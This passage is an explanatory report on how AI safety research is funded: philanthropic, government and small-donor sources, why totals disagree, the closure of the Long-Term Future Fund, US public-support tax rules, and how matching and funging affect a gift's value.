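# Small donations and government budgets as sources of funding for AI safety research, and what larger funding does to the field

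## Who pays for AI safety research, and how is the money counted?

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes work on making systems pursue the goals their developers intend (alignment), understanding what happens inside a model (interpretability), and keeping systems under human control. The money comes from members of the public, wealthy philanthropists, the bodies that fund university science, governments, and the companies that build AI, and nobody keeps an official account of the total.

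A small donation is a gift of up to about $10,000 from a member of the public. The donor can give directly to a research organisation, to a fund whose managers choose the recipients, or through a website such as Manifund, where researchers post proposals and anyone can back one. Many of the larger channels have a minimum. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of who gives what, lists one that seeks donors who give more than $250,000 a year and another whose private funds have a $100,000 minimum.

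The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The couple also support causes other than AI. Forbes India's *Change agents* puts their giving so far at more than $4 billion, with the largest share going to global health. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor, is the original backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which expects to distribute $63.64 million from its main 2026 round.

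Academic funders pay for single projects, usually in a university research group, with grants of roughly $100,000 to $3 million. Some funders are public, like the US National Science Foundation (NSF), and some are private, like Schmidt Sciences. This category overlaps with the previous one. In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, McAleese (2023) was "pretty sure" that philanthropists such as Open Philanthropy paid for most of the university safety groups he named.

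Governments budget tens to hundreds of millions of dollars a year for an institute or a programme. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. Governments also fund outside researchers. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* describes an AISI grant scheme and a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British agency for speculative research.

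Lists of grants leave out what AI companies spend on employing their own safety researchers. Companies also give away money and computing time. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation owns 26 percent of the business. It granted $7.6 million in 2024 and has pledged $1 billion over a year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Only part of the money will go to safety research. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) names health as a major focus, and the programme that covers model safety also covers protecting young users and preparing for biological threats.

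### Why the totals disagree

Estimates of safety funding differ mostly because they define safety research differently. McAleese estimated that universities contribute between $220,000 and $64 million a year. The lower figure covers only academics with ties to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much of the field's early money, while the higher one includes all other academics too. He settled on about $1 million in a normal year, close to the bottom of that range. Anyone who counts mainstream work on robust or transparent AI systems as safety research will get a far bigger number from the same universities.

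Annual totals also depend on when a grant is counted, because a recipient may spend money committed in one year over several. Coefficient Giving recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory. Counting the Epoch grant when it is announced adds $68 million to the 2026 total, while counting it as it is spent adds about $23 million to each of the three years. When giving is growing fast, a year's commitments are much larger than its spending. Pledges can be even less definite. WTOP News noted that the OpenAI Foundation's earlier promise of $25 billion had no time frame. By late September 2026, according to a press report that Manifund cites, the foundation had announced $815 million across all its programmes, approved agreements for over $750 million and paid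 out nearly $200 million.

Funders also give money to one another, which can lead to double-counting. In October 2024 Open Philanthropy gave $15.96 million in general support to Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors and runs funds of its own. Anyone who adds the two organisations' totals will double-count whatever part of that Longview passed on. The same can happen when recipients report their funding. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announces a research organisation's commitments for 2025 from five named backers, who may well have counted the same money. Treating the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round as Tallinn's money would misattribute nearly half of it, because Moskovitz joined him in that round and supplies $29 million of the $63 million.

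Some grants appear in public lists late or never. For 2025, Manifund found $324.3 million in the public database under Coefficient Giving's main AI fund, while Coefficient reports $351 million for a narrower set of work. Manifund's summary table gives $409 million because it adds a second fund for catastrophic risks in general. The database also omits Coefficient's largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for a new alignment organisation called Resolution.

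Gifts of computing time are the hardest to price. In October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia committed computing "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. If that is what a customer would pay, the gift presumably costs Nvidia much less. A laboratory also cannot use it to pay salaries. The £15 million that Transformer reported for a British alignment project combined grants, donated computing and venture capital.

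### The same funder in the same year: $12 million or $168 million

Transformer counted around $12 million of Open Philanthropy money for "technical alignment and oversight projects" in 2024. For the same year Coefficient Giving gives $168 million. One number is fourteen times the other, and nobody need have made a mistake. (Open Philanthropy is Transformer's main funder, as the publication disclosed beside the count.)

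The larger figure covers "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", where field-building means training people, running events and supporting the organisations that others depend on. Transformer's phrase covers only part of technical safety. Neither text lists the grants behind its figure, so readers have to infer the difference from the kinds of grant the funder was making.

Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) records $2.38 million for MATS, a programme in which newcomers do safety research under a mentor. The funder filed the grant under "capacity building", so a count of its AI category leaves it out. The AI category also includes grants that a strict count of alignment work would exclude, such as $1.05 million for tests of what language models can do and $1.72 million to the University of Maryland for a cybersecurity benchmark. Another $3 million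 in the category went to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, and would probably fall outside both totals. The Longview grant of October 2024 is larger than everything Transformer counted. If even half of it belongs under field-building, that half alone equals two-thirds of Transformer's figure.

The narrow figure, $12 million, measures what Open Philanthropy paid people to work on the alignment problem itself. The wide figure is fairer for comparison with a government institute, whose budget also covers security work and testing. Comparing an institute's whole budget with the $12 million would make the government look far more generous than it is.

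### Estimates of the whole field

The first careful estimate of AI safety spending dates from February 2017. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post from the blog of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), put the total at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. In 2014, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley did almost all of the work.

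People usually quote its figure of about $9 million for 2017, which was a forecast made in February of that year. The table in CEA's version has $9.09 million and the chart has $10.5 million. Most of the difference is a guessed $1 million for a rationality-training centre, which the table leaves blank. The post describes the 2017 data as "a very loose guess".

It added up the budgets of organisations that explicitly worked on existential risk from superintelligent machines, and left out mainstream computer science. To count money when the work happened, it spread one large round of 2015 grants over the following years: 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. For companies, the author asked around about how much time researchers spent on safety, then multiplied by $300,000 per person. AI Impacts acknowledges that this last step is unreliable. If a researcher left a poorly paid nonprofit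 job for OpenAI, the estimated spending on that person would rise roughly tenfold, perhaps for the same work.

McAleese used grant databases to add up what the main funders had awarded, leaving out Open Philanthropy's payments to one smaller fund to avoid counting them twice. He treated other sources separately. For four AI companies, he guessed the size of each safety team and multiplied it by the full cost of an employee, which gave $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. This total is uncertain, since his guess for OpenAI was 5 to 20 people. The databases are better evidence than conversations, but they record when money is awarded rather than when it is spent, so an $11 million grant to a Berkeley centre, meant to last five years, is counted entirely in 2021.

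McAleese updated his overview in January 2025 with grant data for 2024. Before that, a reader had drawn up a table of projections for 2024, and comments on the overview show how easily such totals can be wrong. The total was listed as $169 million until somebody noticed that the rows added up to $189 million. That $20 million error was about twice the forecast for the entire field in 2017. Another comment pointed out that the table left out $10 million of OpenAI grants.

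In August 2026 Manifund launched Trace, a database that by November had recorded $3.5 billion in AI safety funding from more than 800 funders, with dated grants going back to 2007. It's the widest count so far, though its total is cumulative. Manifund warns that AI does most of the sorting by cause and may make mistakes, and that the totals for funders who publish nothing are "best guesses". For one fund that distributes tens of millions of dollars, individual grants make up only 9% of the recorded total.

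### What a given sum pays for

The yearly cost of a researcher gives a rough idea of how much work a sum of money can fund. For company staff, AI Impacts used $300,000 in 2017, including overheads and computing, and McAleese's figures for 2023 ranged from $300,000 to $600,000, depending on the company. Independent researchers cost less, and McAleese used a round salary of $100,000. Most of the examples below come from Manifund, and the larger ones come from Coefficient Giving.

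| Sum | Roughly what it pays for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 40 minutes of a company researcher's time, or snacks and a room for a meeting | The smallest grants from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation |
| $3,000 | Travel, an event or a small experiment | BlueDot's average "rapid grant" for AI safety or biosecurity |
| $30,000 | One person for a few months | The average award in a $1 million round for 33 projects |
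| $100,000 | An independent researcher for about a year | Within the usual $10,000 to $150,000 range of the former Long-Term Future Fund |
| $1 million | A project in a university group | US government awards of about $1.5 million for one year |
| $10 million | The start of a new institute | A first grant to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety |
| $35 million a year | An established laboratory that is expanding | Redwood Research's grant, averaged over its two years |
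| $100 million a year | A national institute, or the whole yearly programme of a large private funder | The most that Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation, plans to give in 2026 across all its causes |

A budget of $100 million would employ about 330 researchers for a year at $300,000 each, or about 170 at $600,000 each. Raising that much from the public every year would take a million donors giving $100 each.

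## How much of the money has come from small public donations?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, has run public fundraisers ten years apart that indicate how much an appeal can raise. MIRI announced on the Centre for Effective Altruism's discussion forum that its summer 2015 fundraiser, its largest up to then, had raised $631,957 from 263 donors. The average gift was about $2,400. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that the research team was already growing.

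MIRI ran no fundraisers for six years after 2019. MIRI (2024) gave two reasons: it had received major support in 2020 and 2021, and it had scaled back its research ambitions while it rethought its strategy. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it $4 million, and an anonymous crypto donor gave $15.6 million, almost 25 times what the 2015 drive raised.

The next appeal, in December 2025, had a target of $6 million. MIRI (2025) told donors that the Survival and Flourishing Fund would match the first $1.6 million dollar for dollar. How much a match adds depends on what the matching funder would otherwise have done with the money. By then MIRI had largely moved from technical research to warning the public about a race to superintelligence, so a gift in 2025 presumably paid for much less alignment research than a gift in 2015.

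According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 donors gave $1,802,437. Matching funds brought the total to $3.4 million, which was 57% of the target but still the most MIRI had ever raised in a fundraiser.

MIRI describes the $1.8 million as coming from small donors, but about 50 of the 350 donors gave roughly $5,000 or more. The average gift was about $5,150, so the other 300 or so gave less than the average, and a few large gifts must have raised it. MIRI doesn't publish how much each group gave. Even if the 300 each gave just under $5,000, the top 50 would have supplied 17% of the money. If the 300 gave $1,000 on average, which seems more likely, the top 50 would have supplied 83%.

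The 155 donors who had given before supplied 62% of the money, an average of about $7,200 each, while the 195 new donors averaged about $3,500. MIRI received $514,853 from the public before 25 December and $1,287,584 from that day on, including $582,427, nearly a third of the public total, on 31 December.

MIRI had expected to spend much of the year raising money, but in January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the fundraiser, and shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. Together, these two gave seven times as much as the 350 public donors had. The public supplied 11% of the $16.3 million total, which includes the match and the two later gifts.

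Smaller organisations make similar appeals. AI Safety Camp, which helps newcomers do research and find jobs in the field, asked for donations on Manifund and advertised the appeal on CEA's forum. The Survival and Flourishing Fund was again matching gifts dollar for dollar, with up to $50,000 left to claim by the end of March 2026. Donors had to email their receipts to the camp for their gifts to be matched.

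### The Long-Term Future Fund

Few members of the public can judge a proposal for alignment research, so some give through a fund. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Most of its managers worked part-time and had day jobs in research or in running organisations. Anyone could apply, and most grants went to individuals and new projects. The fund covered long-term risks in general, but in its last few years it mostly paid for work on AI. EA Funds, the CEA programme that included it, reports more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000.

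In *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, two of the managers, Linch and calebp (2023), listed some of what this money had bought. The fund gave $316,000 to an early round of MATS, a mentoring programme that has since become much larger. It also gave $200,000 for computing and stipends at a new alignment group at Cambridge, and $23,544 for twelve episodes of a podcast about AI risk. The managers conceded that, for any particular grant on the list, it was fairly likely that someone else would have paid.

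The LTFF never depended on small donors alone. Open Philanthropy provided 40% of its funding in 2022 according to Linch and calebp, or about 45% according to EA Funds' *April 2023* (2023). Donations from all sources came to $7.4 million that year, so the other donors, including institutions and some rich individuals, gave between $4.1 million and $4.4 million. Outsiders can't tell how much of that came from small donors, because EA Funds had no public record of all its donations. In the comments on *EA Funds a simple analysis of grants*, a member of the EA Funds team said that the dashboard covers individual gifts made through the charity Giving What We Can, and that some of the largest donors give by other routes.

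In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, and its charitable arm, a large donor to AI safety, closed. Donations to the Long-Term Future Fund fell, which its managers blamed on a bad year for technology shares and crypto and on FTX's collapse, which had also left other organisations short of money. By 3 July 2023 the fund had $992,870 in reserve and had been spending about $1 million a month. EA Funds expected about $120,000 a month from the public, which would cover 12% of what the managers thought they could usefully spend.

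Open Philanthropy then replaced its fixed grants with a temporary match. For six months it would add two dollars to every dollar that others gave, up to $3.5 million each for the LTFF and a sister fund for community-building. Even so, the managers expected to be short by $640,000 a month, and at the end of August they appealed to the public. Within about two weeks they had $1.1 million in cash and firm promises, as much as they would ordinarily have raised in nine months. By 21 December donors had used up the match, which means they had given at least $1.75 million in four months.

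Small donors may not deserve all the credit for that result, because the rules of the match also allowed much bigger donors. EA Funds excluded only funders who gave the two funds more than $5 million a year combined, or who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to the wider cause, so somebody who gave $1 million would have counted. One reader wrote that they would have sent $300,000 to $400,000 that day if they hadn't feared that AI safety money helps to advance AI capabilities. That gift alone would have equalled about three months of ordinary donations from the public.

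Another reader, a long-time donor to effective altruist causes, told EA Funds that the two funds looked like a slush fund for insiders to share among their friends, but added that this impression might be outdated or unfair.

Timing was a problem for the LTFF, as it was for MIRI. Linch Zhang thought donors would have given $1 million to $2 million from their end-of-year budgets if the managers had waited for the usual appeal in November. But good applications were arriving in August, and Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, guessed that $100 then was as useful as $140 three months later. A commenter found this implausible, since many of the grants were six- to twelve-month stipends and the fund could have paid half at once and half later. Daniel Eth, a guest manager, replied that more money would let the fund support more people, whereas the commenter had imagined larger payments to the same people.

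According to Manifund, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024, but its yearly totals varied more than that. Linch and calebp put the total for 2022 at $12 million. The LTFF counted about $9.1 million for the year from March 2022, when it funded 263 of 878 applications (30%). *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reported a lower total and a stricter standard, with managers accepting 19% of applications. The later figures in the table come from Manifund, and the 2026 figure is a range because two sets of records disagree.

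| Period | Paid out | Grants |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 to March 2023 | about $9.1 million | 263 |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | $5.36 million | 141 |
| 2025 | $1.16 million | 20 |
| 2026, up to the closure | $0.69 million to $1.52 million | 13 to 18 |

Open Philanthropy seems to have stopped supporting the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) in 2024, according to a working note by Austin Chen, Manifund's founder. Chen thought that donations now came mainly through Giving What We Can, but marked this as unsure. In *A Qualitative Case for LTFF*, from late 2024, one of the fund's managers argued for keeping it going. He said it needed well over $1 million a year because it had to support both career changers and independent researchers. More than two-thirds of the participants in a typical MATS cohort applied to it for money. In 2025 the fund paid out only slightly more than $1 million, an amount he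 had called arguably too small.

### Why the fund closed with money in the bank

The managers announced the closure in August 2026, when the LTFF still held about $3.7 million. That was three times what it had paid out in all of 2025, so a shortage of donations can't have been the immediate reason.

The Long-Term Future Fund's outgoing head explained the decision to close it in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, but stressed that the other managers might disagree with him. In 2017 few other funders were making grants in AI safety. By 2026 several had large programmes for technical research and career changes, and the fund's managers thought they had better uses for their time. One manager, Oliver Habryka, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform on which several funders share the same reviewers.

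He also doubted that full-time grantmakers could do the job well, though it now needed dedicated staff to sort through many small applications. Full-time grantmakers spend little time doing research or building organisations, and he thought their judgement suffered for it. The LTFF had tried to avoid this by using part-timers.

Some of the grants he was keenest on also created the most legal risk for CEA, because they went to individuals, to companies, or to work close to policy. Over time he adjusted which grants he would consider to suit CEA's needs. He thought this was a reasonable tradeoff for CEA, but he didn't want to make it himself.

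All this suggests that the fund was limited by its managers' time rather than by a lack of donors. It had been badly short of money in 2023, but by 2025 it was making 20 grants a year and ended up with more cash than it was distributing. Small donors who give through a fund that relies on a few part-time staff therefore risk having their money sit unspent.

About $2.8 million of the balance is going to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons. The remaining roughly $0.9 million went to start the Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the LTFF at EA Funds. It has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and will mostly make grants below $150,000. EA Funds says that donors of any size can contribute, and argues that people giving on their own tend to find the most visible organisations, which often need more money least. The new fund had published no grants by 1 November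 2026, according to Manifund, but has promised a first report by the end of the year.

Another fund of this kind, Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, is also closing. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, runs a Risks and Resilience Fund for donors worried about global catastrophes. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that Giving What We Can had relied on the LTFF and the Emerging Challenges Fund to allocate that money since 2023.

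### Manifund's donors and regrantors

Donors on Manifund who don't want to pick projects themselves can give to a "regrantor", who decides independently where to send a budget. Donations through the site totaled about $5.9 million for 144 projects in 2025. In 2026, up to 1 November, they totaled $7.05 million for about 167 projects, an average of about $42,000 each.

Manifund doesn't publish how much of this comes from the public and how much from regrantors' budgets. The totals include one large account, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which a former BlackRock portfolio manager set up to pool money from several donors. The fund gave $2.77 million through the site in those ten months of 2026 and $1.75 million in 2025. Subtracting its donations leaves about $4.3 million for the ten months of 2026 and about $4.2 million for 2025.

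Even these sums include a lot of money that didn't come from small donations. One regrantor, Marcus Abramovitch, leads the Falcon Fund, which is offering $500,000 in grants, mostly of $25,000 to $150,000 each. Small public donations therefore total well under $4.3 million, but the exact amount is unknown.

The LTFF's managers pointed out that Manifund doesn't guarantee that anyone with money will look at a given proposal. Applicants also have to make their case in public, which rules out some who have private circumstances to explain.

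### The small-donor share in 2015 and 2025

Small gifts hardly show up in funding databases. Manifund's Trace draws mostly on funders' own lists of grants and on the tax returns of American charities, so a $100 gift appears only as part of an organization's annual total. Any estimate of the public's share has to start from the few appeals and funds that report what they received.

CEA estimated that the whole field spent $3.28 million in 2015. MIRI's summer drive alone raised the equivalent of 19% of that, though some of the money will have been spent later. If half of the drive's total came in gifts of more than $10,000, small donations equalled about 10% of the field's spending. If nearly all of it came in small gifts, and the public gave a third as much again in other ways, the share was about 25%.

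The funders for which Manifund gives a 2025 figure donated about $566 million that year, with some double-counting. By comparison, MIRI's donors gave $1.8 million, the LTFF paid out $1.16 million (a stand-in for what it received, which may have been more), and $4.2 million remained on Manifund after the subtraction. These add up to $7.1 million, or 1.3% of the total. All three channels include large gifts, so 1.3% is an upper limit for small gifts through them. If only a third of the money in these channels came in small gifts, the share was 0.4%. Other appeals and direct gifts could raise it. If they brought in another $7.1 million, and every dollar in all these channels came from small donors, the share would reach 2.5%.

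| | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total for the field | $3.28 million | about $566 million |
| Traceable public channels, gifts of all sizes | $0.63 million | $7.1 million |
| Likely range for the small-donor share | 10% to 25% | 0.4% to 2.5% |
| Best single guess | 15% | 1% |

The totals aren't quite comparable, because CEA's includes a guess at what companies spent on safety researchers, while the 2025 total leaves out company and government spending. Including that spending would make the public's share in 2025 even smaller.

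Small donations grew, but their share of the total fell because wealthy donors' giving grew much faster. MIRI's donors gave almost three times as much in 2025 as in 2015, and the traceable channels together took in about eleven times as much, while the total rose about 170-fold. The gap is probably widening again in 2026. Manifund's estimates for that year add up to about $1.85 billion, including some money for biosecurity. To supply 1% of that, small donors would have to give $18.5 million, about ten times what MIRI's 350 donors gave in its record fundraiser.

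## What can many small donors do that one large donor cannot?

Small donors supply about 1% of the money, but they could still matter if they provide things that other funders can't or won't. Advocates of small donations usually claim four advantages: early money for work no institution will fund, independence from any single funder, evidence of public support, and help in keeping public charity tax status.

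### Early money, independence and public support

*We need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 essay by someone who works on AI safety communications and policy, argues for funding projects early. It claims that good projects often wait three to six months for a decision from a large funder, and that large funders avoid work that might embarrass them. An individual can decide in a day, and a large funder can take over later if the project goes well. The essay expresses confidence that donors should give sooner, but less confidence about how much difference this would make.

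Large funders are getting faster, though. According to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund lets about 40 people approve quick grants from personal budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. These budgets total about $20 million, up from $4 million when the scheme began. Lightcone Commons also invites some people to make immediate grants on their own judgement. Coefficient Giving says it now makes decisions faster, and its new call for founders offers as little as $200,000 to organisations that barely exist yet. So a large donor can also provide early funding if they are willing to let other people choose the grants.

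Small donors can fund projects that other funders turn down. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down, gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. Many of the others were presumably not good enough, but the average award was only $16,500, so two or three small donors could have paid for one more. Small donors probably matter most where a large funder has ruled something out. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving acknowledges that Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, turns down some opportunities that Coefficient's own staff consider outstanding. Its example is conservative groups working on AI policy, so filling that gap wouldn't help technical researchers.

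Independence matters because an organisation with one funder can lose all its funding in one decision. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation for a researcher because it objected to his public statements. The source of the money also affects how much outsiders trust the work. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, can't take money from the OpenAI Foundation, but that an individual's cheque wouldn't compromise it.

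Small donors can give this kind of independence to a small group. A hundred people giving $2,500 each would cover half of a $500,000 budget. They cannot realistically do the same for a large laboratory. Matching Redwood Research's $35 million a year would take 3,500 people giving $10,000 each, every year, which is ten times as many donors as MIRI found for its record fundraiser. A laboratory of that size has to find other rich funders. One of them, the Astralis Foundation, pools money from more than a dozen donors, none of whom dominates, and refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees.

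The number of donors matters most in elections. According to *We need unhobbled donors*, American candidates can accept only $7,000 directly from each donor, so a candidate can raise $7 million this way from a thousand supporters but not from one billionaire. But candidates don't do safety research, and large donors have other ways to influence elections. *Stop donating to AI safety research*, another 2026 post, notes that Meta is spending $65 million on super PACs, which support candidates independently of their campaigns.

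A long list of donors to a research organisation is weak evidence of public support. A legislator would learn very little about what the country wants from a few hundred people who already follow the field, and would learn more from an opinion poll. *We need unhobbled donors* gives no example of a government or foundation that changed its mind because an AI safety group had many small donors.

### The US public support test

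Charity status is easier to assess, because US tax law sets a numerical test for it. Most American AI safety nonprofits are 501(c)(3) organisations, whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. Each is either a public charity or a private foundation, and many qualify as public charities by showing that enough of their money comes from the public.

Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2025), at least one-third of a charity's support over a five-year period must come from the general public, governments and other public charities. Most individual donors, companies and private foundations each count toward that third only up to 2% of the charity's total support. The IRS applies a single 2% limit to the combined gifts of a donor, their spouse, some other relatives and companies the donor controls.

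Suppose a research centre receives $8 million from one private foundation over five years and $2 million in small gifts. Two percent of its $10 million total is $200,000, so only $200,000 of the foundation's money counts as public support, while the small gifts count in full. The centre therefore has $2.2 million of public support, or 22% of its total.

Raising more small gifts also raises the total, so the centre needs more than the missing 11% of $10 million. If *s* is the amount of small gifts in millions of dollars, the centre reaches one-third when

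*s* + 0.02 × (8 + *s*) = (8 + *s*) / 3

which gives *s* ≈ 3.65. The centre needs $3.65 million in small gifts, or $1.65 million more than it has. That's 16,500 more gifts of $100.

Nine new donors of $200,000 each would also be enough, because an organization can pass the test by having many donors, whether or not they are small. An organization funded equally by seventeen unrelated donors would pass without any small gifts, since each donor would count for 2% of the budget, for a total of 34%.

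The centre could also pass the test by taking less from the foundation. With $2 million in small gifts, it could accept about $4.38 million from the foundation. If the foundation wanted to give more and only the test prevented it, each additional dollar in small gifts would let the centre accept about $2.19 more.

A charity with less than one-third public support can still qualify if it has at least 10% and other facts show that it's publicly supported. The IRS considers whether the charity keeps asking the public for money, whether its board represents broad public interests, and whether it provides services directly to the public. The IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* discusses a charity with 15% that can try to qualify this way. The centre in the example, at 22%, could try too. It would need only about $700,000 in small gifts to reach 10%, so its other $1.3 million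 adds much less to its chances of keeping its status.

The 2% limit does not apply to money from governments or other publicly supported charities. If the centre's $8 million came from a government agency, its score would be 100%. The charity can also leave out of the calculation an "unusual grant", which is a large, unexpected gift from a disinterested outsider attracted by the charity's public support. An alternative IRS test counts some income from a charity's own work, which could help a group that charges for training.

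New charities don't have to pass the public support test for their first five years. A charity that reaches one-third public support in one year also qualifies for the next, so a single bad year doesn't necessarily end its public charity status. Universities qualify as schools and don't need to pass the test, so small donors don't affect the tax status of a university research group.

An independent charity that fails every available public support test becomes a private foundation. It can keep working, but The Tax Adviser's *Public support for not-for-profits* warns that the rules for foundations are often stricter and more expensive to follow, and that the change may put donors off. Small donors can prevent this when an organisation has one dominant private funder and is close to failing the tests.

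### When a small gift frees a large funder's money

A gift to a good laboratory doesn't always leave it with more money, because another donor may give less as a result. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, described this problem in 2014 in *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”*. In its example, Alice and Bob are each willing to fill the same charity's whole funding gap. If Alice learns that Bob is going to give, she can keep her money for something else, and the same is true for Bob, so both have a reason to hide their plans and wait.

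Suppose a laboratory needs $1 million for the year and has raised $400,000 from the public, and someone then gives another $100,000. The effect of that gift depends on how the large funder sets its own grant.

| How the funder decides | Its grant without the gift | Its grant with the gift | What the laboratory gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fills whatever gap remains | $600,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
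| It commits $500,000 in advance | $500,000 | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| It pays half of the final budget | $400,000 | $500,000 | $200,000 |

When a large funder covers whatever a laboratory still needs, a $100,000 gift to the laboratory only frees $100,000 of the funder's money. The donor meant to support the laboratory but has in effect given the money to the funder. The funder may spend it on another good project, but if it already has more money than it can spend well, the gift may achieve very little.

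When a funder pays a fixed share *p* of the final budget, each outside dollar brings in another *p*/(1 − *p*) dollars from the funder. That's 25 cents at a 20% share, $1 at 50% and $4 at 80%. This works only if the funder wants to give more and only the share limit stops it, and if the laboratory has a use for the extra money.

In 2014, a donor planned to give $1 million to SCI, a deworming charity that GiveWell thought should raise $6.3 million in total. If GiveWell had adjusted fully for the gift, SCI would still have raised about $6.3 million. If the donor had not told GiveWell, SCI would have raised about $7.3 million. GiveWell and the donor agreed on $6.8 million, so half of the donor's million displaced other money.

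The following year, GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compared three ways to decide how much Good Ventures should give to GiveWell's recommended charities. In "funging", Good Ventures would wait and fill the funding gaps that remained. In "matching", it would give a dollar for each dollar from individuals. In "splitting", it would commit to a fair share in advance, whatever others did. GiveWell chose splitting because it feared that individuals would stop giving if their gifts only saved Good Ventures money. It recommended that Good Ventures give $44.4 million, half of the total gaps it considered suitable for individual donors. This was also enough to cover the most urgent $24.9 million in full.

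Critics disputed Good Ventures' 50% share. *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* argued that Good Ventures was so much richer than the other donors that its fair share was probably above 80%. In a discussion of *How should large donors coordinate with small donors*, Holden Karnofsky, one of GiveWell's founders, replied that full funding would have been a slightly better use of Good Ventures' money, but that individual donors would then have given to worse causes. He guessed that the loss would outweigh the gain. S. Nageeb Ali, an economist whom Open Philanthropy (2016) consulted, hadn't come across splitting before but thought it defensible, partly because the funder doesn't need to negotiate with each donor.

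*Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging when gaps carry over across years* (2016) pointed out a weakness of splitting. If a charity can fill this year's gap next year, a gift today reduces what the funder pays later. Suppose a laboratory wants a $1 million piece of equipment, and each year the funder pays half of whatever is still missing. It pays $500,000 in the first year. A $100,000 gift that year cuts the funder's next payment from $250,000 to $200,000, and the one after that from $125,000 to $100,000. Eventually the funder saves the whole $100,000. This doesn't apply to salaries in the same way, because a laboratory that can't afford a researcher this year loses that year's work. A gift for something urgent is therefore less likely to replace money the funder would have given later.

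GiveWell and Good Ventures dropped the 50% approach in 2016. Good Ventures then based its giving on its own budget rather than on the size of the charities' funding gaps.

### Caps on a funder's share

Some recipients limit how much they take from one source. In 2013, GiveWell decided to ask Good Ventures for no more than 20% of its operating budget. GiveWell's *Change in our fundraising policy for the Open Philanthropy Project* (2015) kept that limit for its work on top charities but let Good Ventures fund 50% of Open Philanthropy's budget, which by then made up about half of GiveWell's expenses. Under a cap like this, a small donation lets the recipient accept more from the large funder. But the recipient can relax the cap when it needs the money, so small donors can't always rely on this effect.

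Coefficient Giving wrote in 2025 that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source. It said this could create an implicit match, in which $1 from another funder unlocks about $1 from Good Ventures. The match is a full dollar only if Good Ventures provides 50% of a grantee's budget, and it falls to 67 cents at 40%. Coefficient doesn't name the grantees or publish their limits. Open Philanthropy never had a firm rule of its own against paying more than half, and sometimes paid nearly all of an organisation's budget.

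A donor can ask the recipient whether it has a cap, whether it has reached the cap, and whether its main funder has agreed to pay more if others do. If any of the answers is no, the gift probably won't bring in any extra money.

### When a matching offer is real

A match adds money only if the matching funder would otherwise have kept it or spent it on something the donor values less. Even then, one more gift may not increase the amount matched. In 2025 the public gave MIRI about $200,000 more than its match covered, so any one donor who gave less than that could have given nothing and MIRI would still have received the whole match. Donors couldn't have known this beforehand, and a gift made early in an appeal is more likely to increase the match. A match is most likely to make a difference when donations will fall well short of its limit and the recipient won't get the unclaimed money some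 other way.

Large funders set conditions for each other too. Jaan Tallinn tentatively offered Lightcone Commons $10 million on condition that other funders put in $10 million. The other pledges on its launch list, as Manifund reports them, came to about $14 million, so a small donor couldn't have affected whether Tallinn paid. He has also offered up to $5 million towards a prize for safety inspections between AI laboratories, at $1 for every $2 from others. An extra $100 for that prize might bring in $50 from Tallinn, provided the others haven't yet given $10 million.

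Coefficient Giving says it has occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches to help grantees find more donors. It invites people who give more than $250,000 a year to ask about these matches, which excludes small donors.

### Is it worth asking the public?

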